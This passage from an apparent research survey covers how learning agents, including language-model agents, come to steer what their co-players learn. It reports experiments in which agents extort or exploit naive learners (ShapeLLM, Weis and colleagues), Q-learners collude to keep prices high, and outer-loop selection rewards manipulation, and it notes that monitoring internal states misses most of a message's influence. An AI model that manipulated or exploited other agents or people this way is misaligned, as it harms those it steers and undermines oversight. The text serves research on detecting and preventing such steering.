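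An example with five agents and no inner loop shows the effect on copying. All five cooperate at first, then agent 1 switches permanently to defection. After each step, the lowest scorer copies the highest. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps, and the third follows from the same rules.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defects: ½ | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 |
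| **2** | Defects: −½ | Defects: ½ | Cooperate: 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2 |
| **3** | Defects: −½ | Defects: −½ | Cooperate: 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator |

After step 5, Agent 2 also copies a cooperator, and defection disappears. A defector benefits from its earlier cooperation only once, so it can't spread its policy for long.

At an interval of one, selection maintains cooperation more easily than it starts it. If four agents always defect and the fifth switches to cooperation, the cooperator scores −1 in its first step, the lowest in the group, so it immediately copies a defector. With a longer interval, that first step no longer affects the score, and the cooperator scores 0 in the last step while the defectors score −½.

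### Correlation without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner with no outer loop. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learner a discount factor of 0 and had it choose at random one time in ten. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be either action, defection would average 0 and cooperation −½, and the agent would learn to defect. But its previous move usually matches its current preference. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns ½, and the estimate for defection rises until the agent switches. Most of its defections then follow other defections and earn −½, so the estimate for defection falls quickly. Because the agent now rarely cooperates, its estimate for cooperation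 still reflects the earlier period, when cooperation earned more, and it soon switches back.

This failure occurred in ten of a set of 30 runs that included the original five. To produce it, Krueger and colleagues had to start each agent in the cooperative state, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. When the failure occurred, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, although the researchers did not prove that it would last forever.

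Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found similar cycles between two separate Q-learners. Each learner starts every round with two dollars and either keeps them or invests them in a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by $g$, between 1 and 2, and splits it equally. Keeping the money always pays more in the current round, but both do better if both invest. The learners have no memory of past moves, so they cannot retaliate. When $g$ was high, they still invested together for long periods, with occasional spells in which both kept their money.

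Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. When one learner starts keeping its money, the other soon does the same, and both learn that keeping it pays badly. Both still have high estimates for investing from when they invested together. In a simplified model where the learners start with identical estimates, coupling can occur only if they explore in less than a fraction $1 - \sqrt{(2-g)/g}$ of rounds. This limit is 67% at $g = 1.8$ and 18% at $g = 1.2$.

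A designer can prevent this coupling by having the learners update the estimates for all actions at the same speed. One way is to have each learner calculate, after each round, what the other action would have earned against the co-player's actual move. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners with uniform updating speeds avoid the cycles and learn not to invest.

Spontaneous coupling comes from out-of-date estimates. It isn't steering in the causal sense, because neither learner's update gives that learner credit for changing the other. But an observer who saw two supposedly myopic agents give up immediate reward and do better as a result could easily mistake it for steering.

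### Moving learners between environments

To counter both effects, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*. They run one copy of the environment per learner, and every learner moves to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next reward of the learner that takes its place. In the formula above, $s$ now depends on another learner's policy, so a learner's expected score falls as its own $p$ rises.

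In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and an interval of one, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Chance may explain some of this, since two lucky cooperators make up a fifth of a population of ten.

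In a simulation of news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders and selected them on accuracy every ten steps. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, selected recommenders caused more change than unselected ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could benefit from changing their readers' interests. With selection in place, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of these changes.

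Farquhar and colleagues repeated this test in their work on path-specific objectives. At first, readers' interests drifted less with context swapping, because moving the recommenders around slowed their learning. But training in varied environments eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which sped up the drift. By the end of training, there was more drift than without context swapping.

They also give two reasons why the method is incomplete. First, each learner returns to the same environment after a full rotation, which weakens the incentive to change that environment but does not remove it. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where the effect of a move lasts only one step, but readers' interests and what a co-player has learned last much longer. Second, the environments gradually diverge, so a learner may move to one where its previous training is less useful.

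Farquhar and colleagues instead applied their path-specific objective to the outer loop, using it to decide which recommenders to copy. The reductions in drift they reported came from this change to selection. A designer could do the same for agents in a game if they had a forecast of what each co-player would otherwise have learned.

Context swapping also makes it harder to learn about a co-player. An agent that moves to a new partner after every update can't rely on its own experience with that partner, so it would need records of the partner's games with other agents.

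### When the other player is someone else

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the "other agent" was the learner's own past action. This is a weak model of a co-player, because a past action has no goals and reflects the learner's policy almost perfectly. Still, the test corresponds to a very simple game with a separate player that plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move. The rewards in this game are the payoffs of −3, −2, −1 and 0 from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 1 added to each and the result halved. The test results therefore apply directly to a tit-for-tat co-player, but most learners respond more slowly and less reliably.

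To see how much this matters, let $\rho$ measure how closely the other player's behaviour follows the agent's own policy, from 0 for a stranger to 1 for the agent's past self. If $q$ is the average rate of cooperation in the population, the expected score becomes

$$\rho p + (1-\rho)q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This rises with $p$ only if $\rho$ exceeds ½. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, where selection favours helping relatives if they are closely related enough and they gain enough compared with what the helper loses. An agent that trains with one co-player for a long time can have a high $\rho$ without being related to it, because the co-player's policy comes to reflect how the agent has treated it.

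In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used population-based training on 50 separate agents, drawing five to play each episode. In one game, Cleanup, players collect apples, but the apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a polluted aquifer, and cleaning earns no reward. When agents were matched at random and selected on their own individual rewards, almost nobody cleaned and total reward stayed close to zero.

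Wang and colleagues then gave each agent a small *reward network*, which added to its reward based on how well all the players were doing, and let selection adjust the network. In Cleanup, this did not help when they matched agents at random, but it helped when they matched agents that had recently cleaned a lot with others that had done the same. Matching cleaners without the reward networks had no effect.

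In another experiment, all five players in an episode shared the same reward network. Selection of that network was based on the group's total reward, while selection of each policy was still based on its own reward. Cooperation then developed even with random matching, and total reward was as high as with matched cleaners. The outer loop had selected for a concern for others that selection on the agents' own rewards would not have favoured.

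These results fit the formula. With random matching, the other players' behaviour is nearly unrelated to an agent's own policy, so $\rho$ is close to 0. Matching similar agents or giving them the same reward network raises $\rho$. But the experiments don't show that selection brings back steering in myopic agents. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so the inner loop could already learn to make investments within an episode. Wang and colleagues also measured only cooperation, not how much one agent changed what another learned.

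### Owners who choose how their agents learn

An outer loop can favour steering even if it chooses only hyperparameters. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, analyses two owners who each use a Q-learner to play for them, for example by setting prices. Neither learner remembers the other's moves. Before play, each owner chooses how often its learner explores, and the owner's payoff is the learner's long-run average reward. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium between the owners, both earn more than they would in the ordinary equilibrium of a single round. In a market, this means prices stay above the competitive level.

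If a learner never explores and its rival keeps defecting, the learner eventually settles on defection and never returns to cooperation. A rival that does explore also learns to defect, but it still cooperates occasionally by accident, so it earns less than it would if both always defected. The rival's owner does better by turning exploration off too, and then the two learners sometimes keep cooperating. Turning exploration off therefore works somewhat like the grim trigger strategy, although nobody programmed the learner to retaliate.

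Conjeaud also simulated a market with 15 possible prices and 40 exploration rates for each owner. In a second equilibrium, both owners chose more exploration than would have maximised their joint profit. A learner that explores more discovers sooner that defection is profitable and can exploit its rival while the rival is still cooperating. If it explores too much, the rival stops cooperating. Owners who choose exploration rates to maximise long-run profit therefore choose them partly for their effect on the rival's learning, although neither learner's update rule gives credit for that effect.

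It is less clear how long cooperation of this kind lasts in other settings. Conjeaud cites Dolgopolov's proof that, for Q-learners that explore in this way, only mutual defection remains stable as exploration becomes very rare. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes earlier work on other learners, which choose among tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. In that work, random fluctuations can make the learners cycle between cooperation and defection.

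The owners in Conjeaud's model know how each setting will perform and choose the best reply to each other's settings, whereas real developers have to find good settings by trial and error. The model therefore shows which settings long-run results would favour, but not how likely developers are to find them.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers also save copies of an agent's parameters during training, called *checkpoints*, and release the one that performs best in tests. If the tests are long matches against co-players that learn, this choice is also an outer loop. We can only infer from the automated cases above whether it brings steering back in practice.

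Selecting a checkpoint once has a much weaker effect than population-based training because it can pick only from behaviour that training has already produced. If every checkpoint cooperates less than 5% of the time in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, so will the selected one. The effect could grow if a developer starts each new training run from the last selected checkpoint, or keeps changing the training settings until long-run results improve, even when nobody involved knows that the improvement came from steering.

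To avoid this, a developer would have to score checkpoints only on short matches, give every checkpoint a fresh copy of the same co-player, and end each match before that co-player updates. In the formula, $s$ would then be the same for every checkpoint, and the more cooperative ones would no longer score higher. Short matches alone would not be enough. Population-based training failed the prisoner's dilemma test even when the score was a single step's reward, because each learner's policy had already shaped its situation.

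Such a test can't show whether an agent will provoke a co-player into lasting retaliation after it updates. The developer could check this in separate long matches, but using the results to choose the best agent would again select for steering. Rejecting only agents whose long-run results fall below some minimum would select for it less strongly, since agents above the minimum would gain nothing from steering further.

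## Agents that learn within an episode, and language-model agents

Steering can also return within a single episode, without any selection among agents, if the co-player learns during that episode. Language models can learn this way. After reading a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task, a language model usually does better on the next example, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model learns from its *context*, the text or history it reads before it acts.

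### A fixed network that still adapts

The policy of such an agent is $\pi(a_t \mid x_{\le t}; \theta)$, where $\theta$ are the weights and $x_{\le t}$ is the history up to step $t$. Training changes $\theta$. After training, $\theta$ stays fixed, but the agent can still play very differently as the history grows.

Learning in context can improve an agent's performance more than updating its weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that work repeatedly in the same environment, such as a code repository or a database. They compared keeping past experience in context with two methods that update the weights. Context alone gave the largest gain, raising average success from 28.8% to 49.4%.

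A naive learner's objective $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ omits the effects of the co-player's weight updates but includes those of its in-context learning. The agent's moves enter the history, the history changes the co-player's later moves, and those moves change the agent's reward, all while $\theta^2$ stays fixed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, in-context learning reveals an incentive that was hidden from the naive learner.

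The hawk-dove co-player that yields after two fights could be a fixed network that reads the number of fights from its context. Over a ten-round episode, always fighting earns 32 and always giving way earns 10, so an ordinary policy gradient can teach the agent to make the co-player yield by fighting. LookAhead would not prevent this, because the predicted change in the co-player's weights during the episode is zero, so the derivative that the stop-gradient blocks is also zero.

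### Agents that watch others learn

Meulemans and colleagues trained *learning-aware* agents, which read a history covering a whole series of episodes. Their naive co-players see only the current episode but update their weights after each one. The learning-aware agent keeps its weights fixed until the series ends, so within the series it can adapt only in context.

In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim −1. A series has 20 episodes of ten rounds, and the two agents play $B = 16$ games in parallel. The naive co-player pools all 16 games for each update, so one action affects its own game until the episode ends and all 16 games afterwards. The credit for an action in game $b$ is therefore

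$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{rest of episode}} r^{b} \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{later episodes}} r^{b'}$$

where $r^b$ is the agent's reward in game $b$. M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues formulate it, lacks the first $1/B$, so it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight. They also tested a rule that credited an action only with later rewards in its own game.

Agents trained with the correct weights first got naive co-players to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of the series. Agents trained with either of the other rules defected from the start. Therefore, with a large batch, only agents with a poor estimator fail to respond to the incentive to steer.

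The results with several learning-aware agents depended on whether the training pool included naive learners. When 75% of opponents were naive learners, the learning-aware agents extorted them but cooperated with each other. They had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced. Without naive learners in the pool, the learning-aware agents all defected. Meulemans and colleagues explain that these agents could no longer watch anyone learn, so they had no evidence that reciprocating changes how others play.

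This also helps explain why LOLA agents cooperate. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual parameters. After only a few simulated updates, that learner still plays much like the real co-player, which is itself trying to steer, so the agent gets some practice against both naive learners and agents that steer. With 20 simulated updates, two LOLA agents earned little because each tried to extort the other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

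They also tested a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid, where each player can briefly freeze the other with a "zap". The learning-aware agents got naive co-players to zap less and do more of the cleaning. Those co-players still earned more than naive learners facing agents trained with the other rules, because less pollution and less zapping meant more apples.

### Best response, extortion, cooperation

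Weis and colleagues removed the naive learners and the long series of episodes. Each episode is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. A learning agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Agents don't know in advance which kind of opponent they face.

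Their main learning agent trains a network only to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, it simulates 15 rounds inside this network and shifts probability towards the action with the better simulated return. They also tested A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that learns without a model.

Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate in this mixed pool. To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

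1. **Best response.** An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during the episode and switch to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. **Cooperation.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then, through weight updates, across them.

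The second stage is the clearest evidence that fixed weights do not protect a co-player from exploitation. The frozen agent could not learn between episodes, but it still adapted within them, and the new agent learned to exploit this while maximising only its ordinary return. Training the model only for prediction did not prevent this, because the new agent chooses its real moves partly for how the simulated co-player reacts to them.

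How much the new agent gained depended on the method. The model-based agent earned about 0.9 per round, which was more than its opponent earned but slightly less than it would have earned under full mutual cooperation. The A2C agent earned about 1.25 against its own frozen opponent. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether A2C had found a better strategy or faced an easier opponent. The third stage was also less stable with A2C. Its agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection.

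Two ablations led to mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of the episode which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies from the pool. This second change also altered the model-based agent's pretraining data, but A2C, which has no such pretraining, defected too.

The first ablation matters for the design problem because it gives the agent its opponent's identity from the start. The agent doesn't have to infer who it is facing, so it doesn't develop the adaptive habits that another agent could steer. In this experiment, preventing those habits also removed the mechanism that led to cooperation.

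Weis and colleagues argue that language models should behave similarly, since they learn in context and train on varied data. Their own agents were small recurrent networks playing one game.

### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues used language models, although in their experiments the co-player learns by updating its weights. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS and Shaper. Standard language models lack Shaper's hidden state, so ShapeLLM writes the memory of earlier episodes into the prompt.

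Both players start from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that follows instructions. The prompt contains the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and the model answers with a single letter. The steering agent, or *shaper*, also sees how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began, for example three rounds of mutual cooperation and five of mutual defection.

A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. As in M-FOS's training, the naive co-player updates after each episode and the shaper updates only after the whole trial. After 200 to 300 rounds of updates, each pair played 100 test games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

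| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The shaper therefore came close to the highest possible payoff, while its co-player kept cooperating even though defecting would have given it about 1. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, then slowly reduced it further. One possible explanation is that the co-player had almost stopped trying defection by then, so it had little evidence that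 defecting would give it a higher payoff. Two naive learners with the same prompts did learn to defect, so it was the shaper's play that kept the co-player cooperating.

In chicken, each pair of naive learners settled on one driver swerving and the other going straight, and which driver swerved varied from run to run. The shaper got its co-player to swerve almost every time.

In the last two games, steering helped the co-player. In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on the hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so that it had nothing to gain from exploiting a cooperator. Both players then did far better than naive learners. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the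 equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects. Whether steering helped therefore depended on the shaper's payoffs as well as its ability to steer.

### Changing the prompt and the opponent

A language model's first moves depend heavily on wording, even on which letters stand for the actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to vary the co-player. They checked 325 pairs of letters and chose pairs that gave the co-player about a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of cooperating at the start (or, in other games, of playing heads or swerving). They also changed how the prompt presented the game.

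| Change | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper, co-player | Matching pennies: shaper | Chicken: shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player starts near 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96 | 3.00 |
| Co-player starts near 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| Co-player starts near 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99 | 2.95 |
| Prompt gives payoffs in a table | 3.50, 0.53 | 0.94 | 2.99 |
| Prompt lists actions in reverse order | 3.99, 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.77 |

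Steering succeeded in every row, but the method needed an adjustment in the last one. Reversing the order made both players choose the first action almost every time, and some runs never moved away from it, so the researchers rewarded varied play early in training for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. One chicken run still ended with both players swerving.

Each row of the table comes from a separately trained shaper, with settings such as the learning rate adjusted to suit the experiment. The table therefore shows that someone who can tune the method can steer many different co-players, but not that one trained shaper could steer a co-player it hadn't trained with.

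Another control gave one naive learner the counts of past outcomes but erased them after each episode, and the learner still trained on one episode at a time. The prisoner's dilemma again ended in mutual defection. In chicken, the starting policies determined which player earned more. The better-informed player first earned 2.60 and its co-player 1.38, which looked like steering, but when the researchers changed the letters for the co-player's actions, the better-informed player earned 1.00 and its co-player 3.00.

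This control is the closest available test of a short horizon for language models, and no steering appeared. But it removed both memory and credit across episodes, so it didn't test the combination a designer most wants, an agent that remembers earlier episodes but gets no credit across episodes. Khan and colleagues' comparison didn't test that combination either.

### Larger models

ShapeLLM's results come from a single small model, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at steering or harder to steer. The closest evidence comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different method. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open language models on a prisoner's dilemma with disguised labels and on two games about dividing items. In one of the division games, Trust-and-Split, players have private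 information about how much they value some coins and exchange messages before each proposes a split.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, which was too cooperative when it ran with little reasoning. Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which replaces the usual weight on the agent's action at step $t$ with

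$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out for each agent than expected. The extra term favours actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has recently done well, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has recently done badly. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this effect.

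The resulting agents earned more together. When Piche and colleagues froze one of them and trained a naive agent against it, the naive agent failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This supports ShapeLLM's broader finding that one language model can guide what another learns, but it doesn't replicate the extreme exploitation that ShapeLLM reported. Training requires access to the other player's advantages, so a developer could not directly use the method against someone else's agent.

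Theory gives reasons to expect more capable models to adapt in context. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that update their beliefs about an opponent and sample from those beliefs eventually play close to a best reply. Together with the second stage of Weis and colleagues' experiment, this result suggests that good reasoning could make a model easier to steer. However, that experiment used simple networks, and a strong reasoner might recognise extortion and refuse to comply.

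### Which part of the co-player is delicate

None of these experiments applied a path-specific objective, so we have to work out its requirements by argument. The designer must first decide which part of the co-player to treat as delicate. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), which concerns attacks on language-model agents, divides a deployed agent into fixed weights, persistent files such as memory and installed skills, and software that assembles the model's context from those files and the current interaction. Each of these can hold something the co-player has learned.

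| What the designer treats as delicate | Influence that still earns credit |
|---|---|
| Weights | Changes to the co-player's notes and to its behaviour in the current conversation |
| Weights and notes | Changes to its behaviour in the current conversation |
| Weights, notes and conversation | None |

The objective in the last row seems safest, but it would make most conversations useless, because in text the agent asks questions through the same channel it could use to manipulate. Suppose the agent asks its co-player for a delivery date, and the default action is to send nothing. The objective scores the question as if the co-player had never read it, so the agent gets no credit for the answer and has no reason to ask. Sahbane and colleagues' second game had the same problem.

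The middle row is a more practical compromise. It lets the agent ask questions, bargain and respond to threats, but gives it no credit for lasting changes to the co-player. It would not have prevented the extortion that Weis and colleagues observed, because all of it took place within one episode.

A designer might instead try to isolate the co-player's opinion of the agent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined a language model's internal layers and written reasoning over 250 games against five kinds of opponent. Of seven groups of concepts, only the two related to punishment and to being exploited followed the structure of the opponent's strategy. Most of the concepts in the internal layers did not appear in the written reasoning for the same round, so replacing only the written reasoning could leave much of the co-player's opinion in place.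 Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the concept controls what the model does next.

In-context learning reduces the computation needed to estimate what a co-player would have learned from a default action. A designer with access to the co-player can run the same network on an altered transcript, rather than repeat the training as they would for a co-player that learns through its weights.

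### Where an episode ends when notes persist

A short horizon removes the incentive to steer a co-player only if it ends before the co-player can react. An in-context learner can react in the next round, so the horizon must shrink to a single round. In Weis and colleagues' game, two agents with that horizon would always defect, each earning 0 instead of 1. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* similarly predicts that myopic reasoning will generally fail to sustain the better outcomes of repeated games.

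Notes create the opposite problem, because they outlast the conversation. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that language-model agents increasingly rely on external memory to accumulate experience across tasks. Suppose two such agents play the two-episode prisoner's dilemma on consecutive days. The co-player writes down the agent's move after the first day, then reads the note and copies that move on the second. The co-player's weights never change, but the agent has the same incentive to steer it as before. An objective that stops at the end of the first day removes this incentive, but one that stops at the co-player's next weight update does not.

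The right cut-off is harder to find when the co-player retrieves only notes that seem relevant, because a note might affect it the next day, a month later or never. To be safe, the agent's objective has to stop at the earliest moment the co-player could read the note, which may be during the same conversation.

Restoring the co-player's old notes after each meeting may not fully reset the co-player. The system in *Memory as a Controlled Process* has a controller that learns from each task's success or failure how best to use the system's memory. Restoring the notes would not undo what the controller had learned.

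The agent's own notes need separate treatment because they can preserve useful information about co-players. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a language model rewrites its memory after each game to adapt to its opponent. In one kind of game, players scored −1.36 without memory, −0.48 when told the opponent's true strategy, and 2.03 with notes from a memory system trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the gain over players told the true strategy mainly to notes that give more useful advice about what to do, so the higher score is not necessarily evidence of steering.

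Such training can still bring back the incentive to steer. If developers reward the notes for results over several games, a note advising the agent to be generous at first and exploit the co-player later would be rewarded, even if the model choosing each move had a one-game objective. *MEMO* (2026) describes a related process that keeps a persistent memory bank and improves a population of prompts over several generations. This outer loop works on text and could favour prompts that steer, for the same reason that population-based training favours policies that steer. Finding out whether it does would require testing it against co-players that learn.

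### What a stop-gradient can block in text

When one language model writes to another, it sends discrete tokens that it has sampled. Ordinary derivatives do not pass through sampling, so a stop-gradient has no gradient to block between the co-player's reply and the sender's weights. The sender still learns from the reward that follows the reply, through the score-function gradient, which a stop-gradient also fails to block in other settings.

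A stop-gradient would matter if developers connected the models through continuous vectors instead of text, or if the agent differentiated through a forecast of the co-player's next weight update, as LOLA does. ShapeLLM does neither, so a designer who wanted to remove the shaper's incentive to steer the naive learner's weights would have to stop crediting the shaper's moves with rewards from later episodes.

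Advantage Alignment's extra term is easier to remove, since it disappears when $\beta$ is set to zero. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient that made Piche and colleagues' models greedy. In a game with messages, that gradient still credits each message with the rewards that follow the co-player's reply.

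## Measuring how much one agent steers another's learning

Showing that one agent steers another requires evidence that the agent changed what its co-player learned and that it chose its moves to cause that change. Most measures address only the change, and the agent's reason for its moves is harder to establish.

### Counterfactual influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far an agent's action shifts what a co-player does next. They replace the action with others that the agent could have taken, work out how the co-player would have responded to each, and average the responses according to how often the agent takes each action. The influence of the real action is the gap between the response to it and this average:

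$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(b \mid a, s)\,\big\|\,p(b \mid s)\,\big], \qquad p(b \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde a} p(b \mid \tilde a, s)\, p(\tilde a \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the co-player's action, $s$ is the situation, and $\tilde a$ is any action the agent might have taken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

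Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability 0.8 after one action and 0.3 after the other, and the agent takes each half the time. The average probability is 0.55, so the influence of the two actions is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.55}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}\approx 0.138, \qquad 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.55}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.45}\approx 0.127$$

The mean is about 0.13 nats. It would be zero if the co-player ignored the agent, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the co-player always copied it.

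The calculation requires more access to the co-player than to the agent, because the evaluator must know how the co-player would have responded to moves the agent never made, with the situation and the co-player's memory held fixed. Jaques and colleagues first read these responses from the co-player's own network. Later they had each agent learn a model of the others. This gave noisier estimates, so they counted influence only on agents within view.

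The mean doesn't show which way the agent's actions shift the co-player's behavior, since it is still 0.13 if we swap the 0.8 and the 0.3. It also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent takes the first action 95% of the time, the mean falls to 0.03, although the co-player responds exactly as before. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, so the agent that wears down the hawk-dove co-player by fighting every round would appear to have no influence.

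Weighting the alternatives equally only partly fixes this. The second fight then scores 0.69, because it makes the co-player yield in the next round. The first fight still scores zero, though the co-player would not have yielded without it. To measure effects on learning, an evaluator can compare the co-player's policies after its next update instead of comparing its next actions. In the two-episode prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates half the time has no influence on the co-player's move in the first episode, but has 0.69 nats of influence on the policy the co-player learns. An exact comparison requires running the update once for every alternative history. With two actions per round, 100 rounds have $2^{100}$ possible histories, so in practice the evaluator has to sample them.

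Jaques and colleagues added the measure to the agents' reward to encourage coordination, not to detect a problem, and their agents collectively earned more in Cleanup and in a game about sharing a limited stock of apples. One agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so another player could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of sight. When agents could also send symbols, the agents most influenced by the messages tended to earn more. But Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent might also influence others uncooperatively, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents are rewarded for having an effect whether or not anyone benefits. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats influence as something to promote.

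A designer could subtract the same quantity from the reward, but an agent could then avoid the penalty by always fighting.

### Replaying a message to a language model

Language models make this kind of replay easier because an evaluator can edit the text they read. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) holds the task and the earlier conversation fixed, changes one message, and compares the receiving model's probabilities for each possible answer.

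*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to repeated games. It rescores the same decision with the partner's real message, with the partner's words attributed to the wrong player, with unrelated filler, and with no message. If the filler raises cooperation as much as the real message does, the partner's words did not cause the increase.

Other measures describe how easily a model changes. *ValueFlow* (2026) shifts the values that a model's peers express and fits a line relating the model's answers to the peers' average. With a slope of 0.4, a one-point shift in that average moves the answer by 0.4 points. A steep slope shows that the model is easy to influence, but not that anyone is trying to influence it.

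Access to a model's internals may add less than expected. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) copied a peer's internal decision state into the receiving model in place of the peer's words. The copied state reproduced at most about 11% of the written message's effect in one pair of models and 4% or less in two other pairs, so an evaluator who monitored only that state would miss most of the message's influence.

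All of these tests measure changes within a conversation. To detect changes in a co-player's weights, the evaluator has to let it train.

### Paired training runs

In a paired comparison, an evaluator trains one copy of the co-player with the agent and another with a reference agent that does not steer. The evaluator then compares what the two copies learned and the rewards they received. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a naive learner as the reference agent for ShapeLLM.

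An agent may earn more than the reference because it steered the co-player or because it would have played better against any co-player. Comparing payoffs alone does not separate these causes, but the evaluator can do so by freezing all the policies after training and swapping partners. For ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, the resulting table would look like this.

| | Co-player trained with a naive learner | Co-player trained with the shaper |
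|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner's final policy** | 1.00 | Not measured |
| **Shaper's final policy** | Not measured | 3.96 |

The difference across the bottom row is the gain from changing the co-player. The shaper ended up defecting almost always. If it also defected against a co-player that had learned to defect, it would earn about 1, so nearly all of its gain would come from steering.

A co-player can behave differently with different partners without having learned anything. Tit-for-tat, for example, defects more against a defector than against a cooperator. The evaluator should therefore test both trained co-players against the same third partner. A long enough test also shows whether the change in behaviour lasts after the agent has gone.

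The choice of reference can determine the size of the measured effect. By round ten, the hawk-dove co-player that yields after two fights has certainly yielded to an agent that always fights. If the reference always gives way, the co-player never yields to it, and the measured effect is 100 percentage points. If the reference chooses at random, the co-player has yielded to it by round ten with probability 98%, so the measured effect is 2 points.

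Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had each language model debate a copy of itself and used where it ended up as its reference point. They then paired different models for 20 turns and measured how far each moved from its own reference point towards its partner's. Claude Haiku moved its partners a lot, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to move. The reference points persisted when the researchers changed the random seed and when they removed the debating roles. Because a copy also influences the model, self-play shows how a model behaves with a similar partner, not how it would behave without any influence.

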